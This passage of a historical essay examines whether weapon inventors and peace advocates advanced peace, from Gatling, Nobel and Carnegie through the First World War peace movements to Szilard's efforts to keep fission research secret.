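Arms makers and armies often worked against the first condition by keeping weapons secret, since a gun cannot deter an enemy who has not heard of it. France developed a rapid-firing gun before its war with Prussia in 1870 but, according to American Heritage, kept it so secret that nobody taught the soldiers how to use it. There was less excuse for ignorance by 1914, because the Warsaw banker Ivan Bloch had published a long study in 1898 arguing that modern firearms would drive armies into trenches and that a great war would ruin the countries that fought it. Many generals accepted that firepower had grown but concluded that they should attack faster.

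Few of the governments that went to war in 1914 expected to suffer the full losses, and their planners mostly hoped for a short war that they would win. For forty years, European officers had seen machine guns used mainly against people who had none. Many Americans also imagined that only their own side would have the decisive weapon. *Urges to violence* (Latiff, 2022) quotes the hero of an 1898 novel who wants "the controlling nations" to hold so much destructive power that nobody can question it. This is Gatling's inequality again, and it gives the stronger side little reason to avoid war.

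The steel maker Andrew Carnegie saw the weakness in the last condition. He told the New York Peace Society in 1909 that nations with large armies and navies were more likely to fight, just as men holding pistols were more likely to shoot. He imagined a drunken quarrel between British and German marines in which one was wounded and both publics became too angry for anyone to hold back. In 1914 the incident was an assassination in Sarajevo, and five weeks later most of the great powers were at war, with mobilisation timetables that put any army that waited at a disadvantage.

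When the armies met, the machine guns did what their inventors had promised, but the soldiers dug trenches instead of going home. American Heritage describes how commanders sent men in frontal attacks against machine guns, then used gas, tanks and aircraft to try to break the stalemate. (It also repeats a naval historian's figure that machine guns caused 92 percent of the casualties. That is far too high, since artillery caused more than they did.)

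Nobel's defenders can fairly reply that no weapon of 1914 could destroy an army corps in a second. If another remark that dynomight quotes is genuine, Nobel had come to doubt that deadlier guns would be enough, and told a friend that war would have to be as deadly for civilians at home as for soldiers at the front. He suggested bacteria. The outbreak of war in 1914 is therefore stronger evidence against Gatling's argument than against Nobel's, which strategists revived once they had nuclear weapons. But Nobel's argument has a flaw that Gatling's lacks, because whenever a weapon fails to prevent a war, its inventor can say that it was not terrible enough and start work on a deadlier one.

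### Carnegie's armour

Carnegie had come to America from Scotland as a boy and built the country's largest steel company. He believed civilised nations would settle their disputes in court, and by the 1880s he was speaking up for arbitration. When the United States Navy looked for an American armour maker in those years, he held back, and a rival, Bethlehem Iron, took the first contract in 1887. Bethlehem fell badly behind, so in 1890 the navy turned to Carnegie, whose firm agreed to make about 6,000 tons of plate at its Homestead works near Pittsburgh. In the lecture *A “Fool for Peace”*, Carnegie's biographer Nasaw (2018) says Carnegie justified the business by insisting that armour was for defence.

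Some of the armour would have protected people poorly. In September 1893, Homestead workers told the navy through a lawyer that the works was hiding faults in its plates. Investigators found that employees had plugged holes in the steel, falsified test results and secretly given extra treatment to the plates that inspectors had chosen for test firing. President Grover Cleveland set the penalty at about $140,000. The company maintained that its armour was sound, but a committee of the House of Representatives that heard the evidence in 1894 condemned the fraud.

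Carnegie also looked for customers abroad. According to Nasaw (2006), his company made many millions from American battleships, opened an office in St Petersburg to sell armour to the navy of Tsar Nicholas II, and tried to sell to Japan's navy as well. Nicholas called the first Hague conference. Russia and Japan fought each other at sea in 1904 and 1905.

A battleship's armour is hardly defensive in any case, because it goes wherever the ship's guns go and lets the crew keep firing for longer. Thicker plate also gives other people a reason to design better shells, as Alfred Nobel was doing at Bofors while Carnegie was making plate at Homestead. Nobel's father had a better claim to making defensive weapons. He made underwater mines for Russia during the Crimean War, and a mine outside a harbour threatens only the ships that come there.

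If Carnegie had refused, it would probably have made little difference to the navy beyond delaying some ships, because Bethlehem was already in the business. Refusing would have mattered more for his standing as a critic of the arms race.

Still, the dates complicate the charge that Carnegie sold armour and preached disarmament at the same time. In his lecture, Nasaw mentions the armour profits while describing the race between Britain and Germany to build dreadnoughts, the large battleships named after one that Britain launched in 1906. But Carnegie had sold his company to J. P. Morgan's new United States Steel in 1901, for $480 million. Nasaw does say in his earlier talk that Carnegie campaigned for naval disarmament while the company was earning millions from armour, but the efforts he describes in detail came after the sale. By then Carnegie no longer ran an armour company, although he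 had been paid in United States Steel bonds, and United States Steel went on making armour.

### What the money bought

In 1903 Carnegie promised $1.5 million for a Peace Palace at The Hague, to house the new Permanent Court of Arbitration and a library. It opened in August 1913. He was slower to pay for campaigning. Nasaw found that by 1908 Carnegie had given peace societies only a few thousand dollars, while giving millions to libraries, universities and museums. Carnegie doubted that the Quakers and other reformers who ran the societies could achieve much, and he preferred to deal with rulers himself.

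The rulers were less impressed. Carnegie helped pay for Theodore Roosevelt's hunting trip to Africa on the understanding that Roosevelt would then urge Kaiser Wilhelm II to agree to arbitration. Roosevelt met the Kaiser in 1910 and told him he was no "peace-at-any-price man". That year President William Howard Taft proposed arbitration treaties, which delighted Carnegie. Carnegie Corporation's *New York Times Letter (1911)* (2015) mentions the explanation that Taft spoke of arbitration to offset opposition to four new battleships from Carnegie and other "peace cranks".

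Carnegie gave $10 million in December 1910 to found the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which he hoped would help Taft's treaties through the Senate. He chose Elihu Root, a senator and former secretary of war, to run it. Root refused to let the Endowment campaign for the treaties. Carnegie would not overrule him, so he spent $10,000 of his own money sending clergymen to lobby their senators. The Senate amended the treaties until little was left of them.

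Root and his fellow trustees preferred international law to protest. Patterson studied 36 leaders of the movement in *An Interpretation of the American Peace Movement, 1898-1914* and found a wide gap between the Endowment and the older societies, many of whose leaders opposed armaments. Some of the trustees were prominent supporters of the Navy League, which lobbied for a bigger fleet. After 1911 the Endowment paid a yearly grant to the American Peace Society, founded in 1828, which used the money to support its affiliated groups. The grant was tiny compared with what the Endowment spent on international law and other work with no pacifist aims, but the society came to depend on it. By 1913 several trustees were suggesting that the Endowment cut the grant unless the societies dropped their pacifism.

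This looks like an early case of co-optation, though money was only part of the problem. Patterson also blames the leaders, who were mostly educated, well-off Protestants from the big eastern cities. They relied on friends in government and made little effort to win over workers or immigrants. Americans founded more than 45 peace societies in the decade before the war, but few had much of a following. Because the leaders rarely argued in public, they could overlook how much they disagreed. Edwin Mead, a Boston campaigner against armaments, called it "ridiculous" to think that the Endowment's trustees did not want arms reductions.

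In February 1914 Carnegie gave $2 million to a new body, the Church Peace Union, to do the campaigning that the Endowment would not do under Root. It arranged a conference of churchmen in Germany for that August. War broke out as the delegates were gathering, and Carnegie had to pay to get them out. He thought Britain was right to fight for Belgium, but he pressed President Woodrow Wilson to arrange a settlement. When he saw that neither side wanted one, he stopped writing even to his closest friends. Nasaw later told HistoryNet that the institutions Carnegie funded had plainly not brought peace but had, in Nasaw's view, helped to promote it.

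Patterson finds that when war broke out in 1914, almost all the American peace societies either avoided the question of neutrality or were too divided to influence President Wilson, and that their more active members left to found new ones. The Carnegie Endowment supported the war once the United States entered it in 1917.

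## Peace advocates who joined the war effort, 1914 to 1918

Europe had 190 peace societies in early 1914, some with thousands of members, according to 1914-1918-online's *Pacifism* (2014). They published 23 periodicals in ten languages. On 31 July about fifty of their leaders met in Brussels and begged governments not to mobilise, but within a week most of the movement had taken sides in the war.

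These people thought their country was defending itself or, in Britain, defending Belgium, whose neutrality Germany had violated. Few had decided that weapons were good for peace. The violation of Belgian neutrality persuaded perhaps two-thirds of the British movement to support the war. The German Peace Society told its members that every German now had to do his duty to the fatherland, whether or not he believed in peace. In August 1914, each group got most of the facts behind its argument from its own government.

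### The socialists vote for the war

The Social Democratic Party of Germany had the best chance of resisting. It had about a million members, had won a third of the vote in 1912, and held large demonstrations against war in the last days of July 1914. On 3 August its members of parliament agreed among themselves, by 78 votes to 14, to approve war credits, which would let the government borrow five billion marks to pay for the war. The next day they voted for the credits as a bloc, and Hugo Haase, a party chairman who had argued against approval, had to read out the statement that the party would not desert the fatherland in its hour of danger.

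German socialists had several reasons to support the war. Russia had mobilised, and they thought the Tsar's government the most oppressive in Europe. As 1914-1918-online notes, socialists had long accepted that workers could fight in a defensive war. Party leaders also feared that the government would ban the party and seize the trade unions' funds if they refused to support the war.

The war credits would have passed without socialist votes because the other parties had enough of their own. But by voting for them, the socialists showed millions of workers that their own party considered the war legitimate. The vote also wrecked the Second International, the federation of socialist parties that had promised to resist a war together. In France, on 31 July, a nationalist had murdered Jean Jaurès, the socialist leader who campaigned hardest against war. Within a month two French socialists had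 joined the government. In 1915 Albert Thomas, a follower of Jaurès, took charge of making the army's guns and shells.

The German Social Democratic Party split gradually over the war. Karl Liebknecht voted alone against further war credits in December 1914, and a year later twenty Social Democrats voted against them. The party expelled the dissenters at the start of 1917, and in April they founded the Independent Social Democratic Party at Gotha. By then the old party's membership had fallen to about 243,000, though much of the fall was due to conscription. Some of the dissenters founded the Communist Party at the end of 1918, and in January 1919 irregular troops serving a Social Democratic government murdered Liebknecht and his colleague Rosa Luxemburg.

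The leaders who voted for the war credits gained influence. They entered the government in October 1918 and led the new republic a month later, when they brought in votes for women and an eight-hour day. They also took over responsibility for the lost war from the generals who had run it.

### Lloyd George and the shells

David Lloyd George made his name in Britain by opposing the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, in which Britain conquered two South African republics. When he went to speak in Birmingham in 1901, a mob stormed the hall, and he escaped disguised as a policeman. By 1914 he was Chancellor of the Exchequer, in charge of the budget, and wanted to cut naval spending. In a newspaper interview on New Year's Day, he said it was the best moment in twenty years to overhaul spending on arms. The headlines included "Arrest this Organized Insanity". The Spectator's hostile *News of the Week* (1914)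 called him a quick-change artist who had gone over to the pacifists.

Lloyd George was still hopeful in July 1914. On the 23rd, the day Austria delivered its ultimatum to Serbia, he told the House of Commons to expect "a substantial economy" in naval spending the next year, according to the World Socialist Movement's *Lloyd George as Old Moore*.

Lloyd George had never opposed all wars, and in 1911 he had publicly warned Germany off Morocco. *Lloyd George, David* (Packer, 2014) describes him as very reluctant to enter the war in 1914, until he dramatically changed position and backed the cabinet. Two other ministers, John Morley and John Burns, resigned instead. Lloyd George was soon arguing against colleagues who wanted to limit Britain's part in the war. In May 1915, with the army short of shells, he took charge of a new Ministry of Munitions.

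He left for the War Office in July 1916, so the figures that his successor, Edwin Montagu, gave Parliament that August fairly reflect what the ministry achieved under him. The Spectator (1916) reported that Britain now made as many shells in a week as it had in the whole first year of the war. Factories turned out twice as many big guns every month as the army had owned the summer before. According to the Lonsdale Battalion's *The British Empire at War*, they now matched the full 1914–15 output of ammunition for the standard 18-pounder field gun in three weeks, of medium shells in eleven days and of heavy shells in four. More than 2.25 million people worked under the ministry by June 1916, about 400,000 of them women.

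Sir Stanley von Donop, the general who had run munitions for the War Office until Lloyd George displaced him, thought Lloyd George was getting too much credit. The National Archives' *Delivering goods* quotes von Donop as saying that Britain produced 1.2 million shells in October 1915, none of them from the ministry's own orders. A ministry statistician agreed that those orders yielded nothing until 1916. But many of the War Office's orders were badly late, because one factory had shell cases but no detonators while another had detonators but no cases. The ministry moved the parts to whichever firm was closest to finishing. It was quicker with simpler weapons, and by November 1915 it was overseeing the production of 800,000 hand grenades a week.

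Packer connects this energy with Lloyd George's earlier work on social reform. Lloyd George had set up national insurance in 1911, and he believed in using the state to get large things done. A career general did not have that experience, so the former critic of arms spending was probably more useful to the war effort than a lifelong supporter of it would have been.

Lloyd George's success hurt his old supporters. He backed conscription, which offended many on the Liberal Party's left wing, known as the Radicals, and in December 1916 he became prime minister with Conservative support. The Liberals split and never again governed on their own. Several of the Radicals who had opposed the war later joined the Labour Party.

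### Preparedness in America

The United States stayed neutral for more than two and a half years, so its peace advocates had longer to decide what they thought. Their first big argument was about preparedness, the campaign of 1915 to 1917 to enlarge the army and navy before any entry into the war. Former president Theodore Roosevelt and General Leonard Wood led the campaign. Their supporters held that a strong country could protect its rights and was less likely to be attacked. Preparedness gained many followers after a German submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, killing nearly 1,200 people, including 128 Americans. By the end of that year President Woodrow Wilson, who had resisted preparedness, had his own preparedness programme.

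Several leaders of the richer peace organisations supported military preparedness. Joseph Choate, vice-president of the Carnegie Endowment, was also honorary president of the National Security League, the main preparedness lobby. His fellow trustee Robert Bacon ran for the Senate in 1916 on a preparedness platform. Samuel Gompers, head of the American Federation of Labor, had belonged to many peace societies, but he came out for preparedness in January 1916.

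Hallgren (2014), in *Toward Peace with Justice*, calls the position of Carnegie's Church Peace Union "peace with preparedness", meaning that countries would need armies until there was enough international law to replace them. Yet the Union's officers took part in a mass meeting against larger military budgets, and its trustees voted to oppose military training for schoolboys.

The opponents founded the American Union Against Militarism in late 1915. Jane Addams, who ran a famous settlement house for Chicago's poor and led the new Woman's Peace Party, gave their reasoning: "If we get ready for war, it will surely come." They had some success in 1916, when Congress turned down the War Department's plan for a large new reserve army. Congress still ordered many warships, but the same law authorised the president to take part in a disarmament conference after the war.

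The United States entered the war in April 1917, as Addams had predicted, but the new warships had little to do with it. Germany had announced on 31 January that its submarines would sink ships without restriction, and its commanders expected to win before an American army could reach France. They might have been more cautious if the United States had already had a large army ready.

### Henry Ford's ship and Henry Ford's engines

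Henry Ford, the car maker, changed sides quickly. In late 1915 the Hungarian campaigner Rosika Schwimmer and a young American, Louis Lochner, persuaded him to pay for a conference of neutral countries that would offer to mediate. Ford chartered an ocean liner to take the delegates to Europe, and it sailed on 4 December. He hoped that the soldiers would climb out of the trenches on Christmas Day and go home. He had recruited few well-known people and had no plan for what to do on arrival, and the newspapers made fun of him. Ford left the party in Norway before Christmas. The conference he was paying for still met, first in Stockholm and then in The Hague, and held tentative talks with diplomats from both sides.

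In February 1917, days after Wilson broke off relations with Germany, Ford said that if war came he would put his factory at the government's disposal and take no profit. His company went on to build 3,950 Liberty aircraft engines and more than 400,000 cylinders for them, along with nearly 40,000 cars, trucks and ambulances for the army. It also shipped about 6,000 tractors to Britain, where Lloyd George's old ministry had placed the order so that the country could grow more food. Ford had promised to mass-produce anti-submarine boats as he did cars, but by the end of 1918 the navy had received only seven of the 112 it ordered, and it got 60 in all. Biographers have found no record that he gave back his war profits.

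1914-1918-online finds no religious or philosophical basis for Ford's pacifism. He distrusted special interests, especially the arms makers he thought had caused the war. That would explain why he gave up so little in 1917, since working for nothing can meet an objection to profiteering, though not an objection to killing.

### The peace organisations declare for the war

Two weeks after Congress declared war, the trustees of the Carnegie Endowment resolved unanimously that the best way to promote lasting peace was to fight Germany "to final victory for democracy". The executive committee repeated this on 1 November 1917, after hearing that German propagandists were reporting a widespread American movement for immediate peace. It also argued that Germany's faith in its military power blocked every other step towards peace, and that only defeat would break that faith.

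Nicholas Murray Butler, who ran both Columbia University and the Endowment's educational work, sent the new statement to the Secretary of State on 9 November. In his letter, *The Director of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Nicholas Murray Butler)* (1917), he wrote that a copy would go to every important newspaper and public figure in the world. He hoped the German and Austrian press would pick it up from neutral papers, and he offered enough copies for every American diplomat and consul.

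Besides issuing statements, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace offered its whole international law division to the State Department in April 1917, and the division did little but the department's work until the peace conference. The *Epitome of the Purpose, Plans and Methods of the Carnegie Endowment* (1919), which the Endowment published, reports this and also mentions that one of the Endowment's three buildings opposite the White House went to the Committee on Public Information, the government's propaganda bureau. Meanwhile the Endowment was withholding studies of armaments in many countries, which had been ready when war broke out in 1914, because its executive committee thought it unwise to publish them.

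The League to Enforce Peace had the most consistent case for supporting the war. Led by former president Taft, it had advocated since June 1915 for a league of nations whose members would use economic and military force against any member that went to war without first taking its dispute to a court or a council. *The War for Peace* (Call, 1918) prints the League's statement that it was "committed in advance" to supporting the war. Its members had opposed force only when one country used it for its own ends. Their principle did not quite cover this war, however, because no league of nations existed in 1917 and Germany had not agreed to join one. Taft himself said that Germany's submarine attacks brought America into the war.

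The Church Peace Union was so divided that it could not issue a policy for months. In December 1917 it declared its full support for the war. One of its board members joined an advisory committee of the propaganda bureau, and the Union advertised the connection on its stationery. Hallgren thinks it did this to quiet doubts about its loyalty, at a time when many people associated the word "peace" with treason.

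### The argument of *The War for Peace*

Arthur Call, the secretary of the American Peace Society, compiled *The War for Peace* for the US government's Committee on Public Information, which published it in March 1918 and sent it free to anyone who asked. It collects statements by peace organisations and well-known peace advocates. The statements are mostly official, and they show how people who had worked against war for years explained their support for this one. They don't show how common that support was among peace advocates, because the government had no reason to print anyone who disagreed.

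Call's society had spent nearly a hundred years trying to replace war with legal judgment, and people kept asking how it could support both peace and the war. He first replies that the courts between nations had stopped working, so the US government was the only machinery of law left, and people who believed in law had to stand by it. He says everything changed at 1.18 p.m. on 6 April 1917, when Wilson signed the declaration of war.

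William Jennings Bryan resigned as Secretary of State in 1915 because he thought Wilson's protests to Germany risked war, and he opposed entering the war until Congress voted for it. After the vote, he wrote that discussion was over and that citizens of a democracy had a duty to obey. He thought even a man whose conscience forbade him to fight should accept prison or death without complaint, though citizens could still write privately to their representatives.

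This reasoning gives a pacifist a reason to obey the law, but not to stop arguing. People often campaign against existing laws, and Congress can repeal them. Call also stretches the meaning of "law". His society had wanted rules that would bind governments, but he was now asking citizens to obey a government at war.

The pamphlet's second argument is that only victory could bring peace. Taft thought Roosevelt could sensibly help Russia and Japan compromise because they were fighting over territory, but that no compromise over slavery was possible in the American Civil War. He thought German militarism was like slavery. A negotiated peace would leave Germany free to start another war when it was ready, while he expected an Allied victory to make peace permanent.

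The most persuasive witness for this view is Vernon Kellogg, who, unlike most of the contributors, had met the people he was writing about. He had spent two years as a neutral feeding civilians in occupied Belgium and northern France. He came back hating war even more than before, but he had also come to believe that the Germans had made war into a philosophy and would give up that philosophy only if they were defeated.

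Taft was wrong to expect a permanent peace, as was clear by 1939. His defenders can say that the Allies won the war and then spoiled the peace. Call had warned of this in January 1918, when he wrote that punitive indemnities would at best lead to a short peace and "another and probably more terrible war". The next year Lloyd George helped write the clauses of the peace treaty on which the Allies based their demands for reparations. The peace advocates who supported the war had set a condition for it, but they had no way to make the Allies meet that condition.

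Call's third argument is that anyone who keeps opposing the war is helping Germany. He concedes that the radicals are "perfectly sincere", but says they prolong the horror and "toy with treason". Clarence Darrow, a lawyer famous for defending trade unionists, goes further and says that a man who asks the government to state its peace terms is working for Germany, even if he does not know it. Five women from the peace movement write that people who keep calling for peace are lengthening the war.

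This argument had some merit. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who went to prison in Britain for opposing the war, later conceded that Germany's peace offers were illusory and that he and other pacifists had taken them too seriously. But Call applied the argument inconsistently. In December 1917 he wrote that raising questions about annexations and indemnities comforted the enemy. A month later, after Wilson had spoken on the subject, Call discussed them himself and quoted with approval a formula that ruled both out. The People's Council, an alliance of socialists, pacifists and trade unionists that he had called deluded, had been asking for much the same thing since the summer of 1917.

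### What happened to those who held out

Call attacked recent colleagues. He named the People's Council and the American Union Against Militarism, and said their "stupid proceedings" were seriously injuring the cause of international peace.

Other peace advocates had more power over the dissenters than Call did. Butler told Columbia's graduates in June 1917 that "what had been folly was now treason", and in October the university dismissed two professors, one for his work with the People's Council. In September, the governor of Minnesota had banned the Council from meeting in his state. When the Council moved its meeting to Chicago, the governor of Illinois sent soldiers to stop it. That week, Gompers became president of the American Alliance for Labor and Democracy, which the Committee on Public Information was paying to win workers away from the Council. He said in his acceptance speech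 that he had once believed workers everywhere would stop work to prevent a war, and that he had lived in a fool's paradise until 1914.

Older peace organizations that stayed neutral also lost influence. The International Peace Bureau, which was supposed to link the national societies, split ten to ten in January 1915 on a motion condemning Germany and Austria, and had no influence for the rest of the war. In Britain, the Peace Society, the largest of the old groups, would not condemn the country's entry into the war. People who did condemn it founded the Fellowship of Reconciliation for religious pacifists and the No-Conscription Fellowship for men who refused to serve. The government imprisoned the latter's chairman, Clifford Allen, and Russell took over for a time.

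Germans who still opposed the war had less freedom to do so. A small group of intellectuals, socialists and pacifists founded the New Fatherland League in Berlin in the autumn of 1914 to work for a negotiated peace. Albert Einstein, who privately hoped that the Allies would win, regularly attended its weekly meetings. The government banned the League early in 1916. It also imprisoned Clara Zetkin, a leading socialist, for circulating an anti-war manifesto that she and other socialist women had agreed on in Switzerland.

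The most durable new organisation came from the campaign for women's votes. In April 1915 about 1,100 women, most of them Dutch, met at The Hague to ask neutral governments to mediate. Addams chaired the congress. Only three of the 180 British women who signed up arrived, because the Admiralty closed the English Channel. The congress sent envoys to the governments at war and set up a permanent committee. At Zurich in May 1919, the committee became the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, with Addams as president. Its members condemned the terms of the peace treaty as likely to lead to new wars.

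The American Union Against Militarism broke up over how far to go in opposing the war. Some of its members began defending people the government had arrested for speaking against the war or refusing to fight, and after the war they founded the American Civil Liberties Union. Courts-martial sentenced 17 conscientious objectors to death and 142 to life in prison. The army executed none of them, and the last prisoners went free in 1920.

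The dissenters recovered their reputations surprisingly quickly, at least in Britain. Ramsay MacDonald resigned as leader of Labour's members of parliament in 1914 because he opposed the war. He lost his seat in 1918 but was prime minister by 1924. In 1931 the Nobel committee split the Peace Prize between Addams and Butler.

### Whether supporting the war bought the League of Nations

The best defence of the peace advocates who supported the war is that they used their access to officials to work on the peace. Once the Church Peace Union had backed the war, it could work with Colonel Edward House, Wilson's closest adviser, on plans for a world organisation. Its education secretary, Frederick Lynch, went to Paris in January 1919 for the League to Enforce Peace and joined a group that regularly met members of the committee drafting the League of Nations' Covenant. One evening Wilson explained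 his preferred plan to the group. The Carnegie Endowment's secretary was a technical adviser to the American delegation. Hallgren argues, surely correctly, that the Union could not have had this kind of access if it had actively opposed the war.

This is an early form of the inside-influence argument, which holds only if the access changed something. Wilson was hearing about a league of nations well before any of these organisations joined the war effort. Peace campaigners met him more than twenty times while America was neutral, and he called the resolutions of the Hague women's congress "by far the best formulation" anyone had yet produced. In Britain the Union of Democratic Control, whose founders had opposed entering the war, made a league one of its four demands in 1914. Patterson concludes that the new American groups encouraged Wilson's interest but that none had enough influence to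 convert him to its own formula. If so, the supporters who reached Paris probably helped with details of a plan Wilson already wanted.

Peace advocates who supported the war might have had more influence at home. The Church Peace Union's wartime speaking committee wrote to 80,000 ministers, and more than 17,000 signed a petition to the Senate for the League of Nations, but the Senate still refused to join. Charles Macfarland, one of the Union's trustees, blamed party politics. The advocates also disagreed among themselves about what to do after victory. Some of the opponents Macfarland had in mind sat on the Union's board, and Elihu Root, the Endowment's president, wanted the Senate to attach conditions before it accepted the treaty.

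Henry Ford came closer than most of these advocates to changing the Senate's decision on the Treaty of Versailles. At President Wilson's request, he ran for the Senate in Michigan in 1918 as a supporter of the League of Nations. His opponents attacked his pacifism and his son Edsel's exemption from the draft, and he lost by a few thousand votes. The Republicans took the Senate by 49 seats to 47, which let Henry Cabot Lodge, the treaty's chief opponent, chair the committee that considered it.

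Several of the supporters had second thoughts. According to Hallgren, the Church Peace Union's officers in the 1920s regretted not having done more to prevent the war and were deeply suspicious of the War Department they had recently praised. In 1925 the Union worked with a conference of Protestant and Orthodox churches that professed repentance for their failures of love and understanding. In 1942, when the United States was at war again, Providence's *The Church in World Wars I and II* complained that in 1917 the churches had uncritically treated the Allied cause as the cause of Christianity. It gave the speaking committee set up by the Church Peace Union as the clearest case.

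## Building a weapon for fear that an enemy will build it first

The peace advocates who backed the war in 1917 wanted to defeat an army that already existed, whereas the physicists who started work on an atomic bomb feared a German bomb that they knew almost nothing about and that Germany never built. Szilard had worried about such a weapon the longest.

In 1932, while still in Berlin, Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, written in 1913, in which a world war fought with atomic bombs destroys the great cities. He recalls in *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968) that the book impressed him, but he took it for fiction. In September 1933 he read in a London newspaper that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed industrial power from atoms as moonshine. He was crossing Southampton Row when it occurred to him that an element that absorbed one neutron and gave off two could sustain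 a chain reaction.

Szilard did not know of any element that could sustain a chain reaction. He wrongly suspected beryllium, and wanted money to test all 92 elements. Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, told him that a Russian government might pay for such a fantastic idea but an English one would not. Szilard was therefore warning people about a chain reaction while looking for money to find one. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, he was later glad that he had not begun the search in Britain, because if he had, Germany might have got the bomb first.

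Szilard said that he gave his 1934 patent to the British Admiralty because that was the only way to stop it becoming public. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks Szilard mainly wanted the attention of military and technical experts, who he hoped would pay for research. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he told Grace that such experts were sure to look closely at a secret patent. In its summary of Grace's study, MIRI leaves the motive open and concludes that the patent did not keep the technology secret or interest the military.

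The patent contained little worth hiding. Nagamiya says it described the concept of an atomic bomb, but Wellerstein went through the text on his blog, Restricted Data, and found that it described no bomb and not really a reactor either. Szilard relied on hypothetical clusters of two or four neutrons, and one of the reactions he proposed would have used up energy instead of releasing it. He separately warned the British government that bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones might be possible, but he didn't know how anyone could make one. By December 1938 he had given up and written to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard about fission and cancelled the withdrawal.

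### The attempt to stop publication

Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, and Szilard wanted to keep the answer from Germany. Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Italy, replied "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent, and their colleague Isidor Rabi pointed out that 10 percent is not remote if one may die of it. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* quotes Szilard's later view that both men were trying to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

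In his February letter to Joliot, Szilard had promised to cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in the journal *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing in separate experiments at Columbia. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* quotes Szilard's later remark that he had little doubt that night that the world "was headed for grief". German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. Within days Szilard and Edward Teller were urging Fermi to hold back the results. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers.

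On 31 March the Austrian refugee Victor Weisskopf cabled Szilard's plan to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. The plan sensibly addressed the main reason a scientist might publish anyway, which was the fear of losing credit. Blackett and another British physicist, John Cockcroft, promised their support. A group in Washington also working on fission agreed to cooperate, and so did Niels Bohr, though he doubted that fission could make a bomb.

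Joliot refused, cabling that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work on neutrons. Szilard replied that this report was about a few neutrons that appear some seconds after fission and was harmless, but Joliot still decided to publish. Weart explains that the French thought a bomb was many years away, believed in open science, and needed discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were proposing it, and they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr.

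On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. George Thomson warned the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Official research on uranium soon began in both countries.

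Secrecy worked better in 1940. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found it was low enough for graphite to work as a moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the head of the department, made the same request, and Fermi gave in. German scientists later mismeasured the absorption and gave up on graphite. They turned to heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium, but never had enough of it.

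In May Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that reactors would produce plutonium and that it too could undergo fission. By the summer, without any order from the government, the physicist Gregory Breit had arranged for American journals to send him all papers on fission before printing them.

According to MIRI, Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. She adds that this may have made little difference, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The secrecy also had drawbacks. Weart notes that British researchers, who did not have Fermi's figure, also thought carbon was an unlikely choice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed the reason, and wrote to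 Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

### Einstein's letter and the first reactor

By 1930 Einstein was a leading figure in the world pacifist movement and often spoke against compulsory military service, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *Europe at War*. Hitler's rise changed his mind about what pacifists should do. "My views have not changed," he told a French pacifist in 1933, "but the European situation has" (quoted in Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*). He thought western Europe had to rely on military defence while Germany was rearming. By the time he signed Szilard's letter, he had accepted armed defence against Hitler for six years.

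In July 1939 Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner visited Einstein on Long Island because they feared Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, and Einstein knew the queen of the Belgians. Einstein had not heard that a chain reaction might be possible, but he saw at once what it would mean. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to Roosevelt, advised Szilard to write to the president instead, and delivered the letter in October. Szilard wanted only the government's blessing, which he hoped would help him raise private money. At the first meeting of Roosevelt's uranium committee, an army officer told the physicists that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good.

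By February 1940 the government had done little, so Szilard wrote a paper on how to build a graphite reactor. He told Einstein he would publish it unless the government asked him not to and took some action. Einstein passed this on, and Szilard got another meeting. The threat was awkward because Szilard had spent a year asking others not to publish, though he had also asked the journal to delay his paper.

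Wellerstein told Grace that Einstein's letter, which popular accounts often say led to the Manhattan Project, probably had almost no effect on when the bomb arrived. The committee paid only for experiments to test whether bombs or reactors were feasible during the war, and by 1941 the Americans thought a bomb was probably too difficult. British scientists had concluded that the United States could build one, but the committee's chairman did not circulate their report, so an emissary came from Britain and persuaded Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of American war research. Bush took over the work and in late 1942 asked for a full production programme, which he thought would cost $400 million but ended up costing $2 billion. Grace also concluded in her own study that the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration.

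If Wellerstein is right, Szilard's letter mattered less than people think, but fear of Germany still mattered a great deal. Frisch and Peierls, whose calculations led to the British report, had also fled the Nazis. They wrote in 1940 that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb and that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar one.

On 2 December 1942, after the Chicago reactor had run, Szilard shook Fermi's hand and told him that it would go down as a black day in human history. In a recording that the American Institute of Physics has transcribed, he says that "we had no choice, or we thought we had no choice," because the Germans had the knowledge and the people to build a bomb and could have forced America to surrender.

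### What Germany decided in 1942

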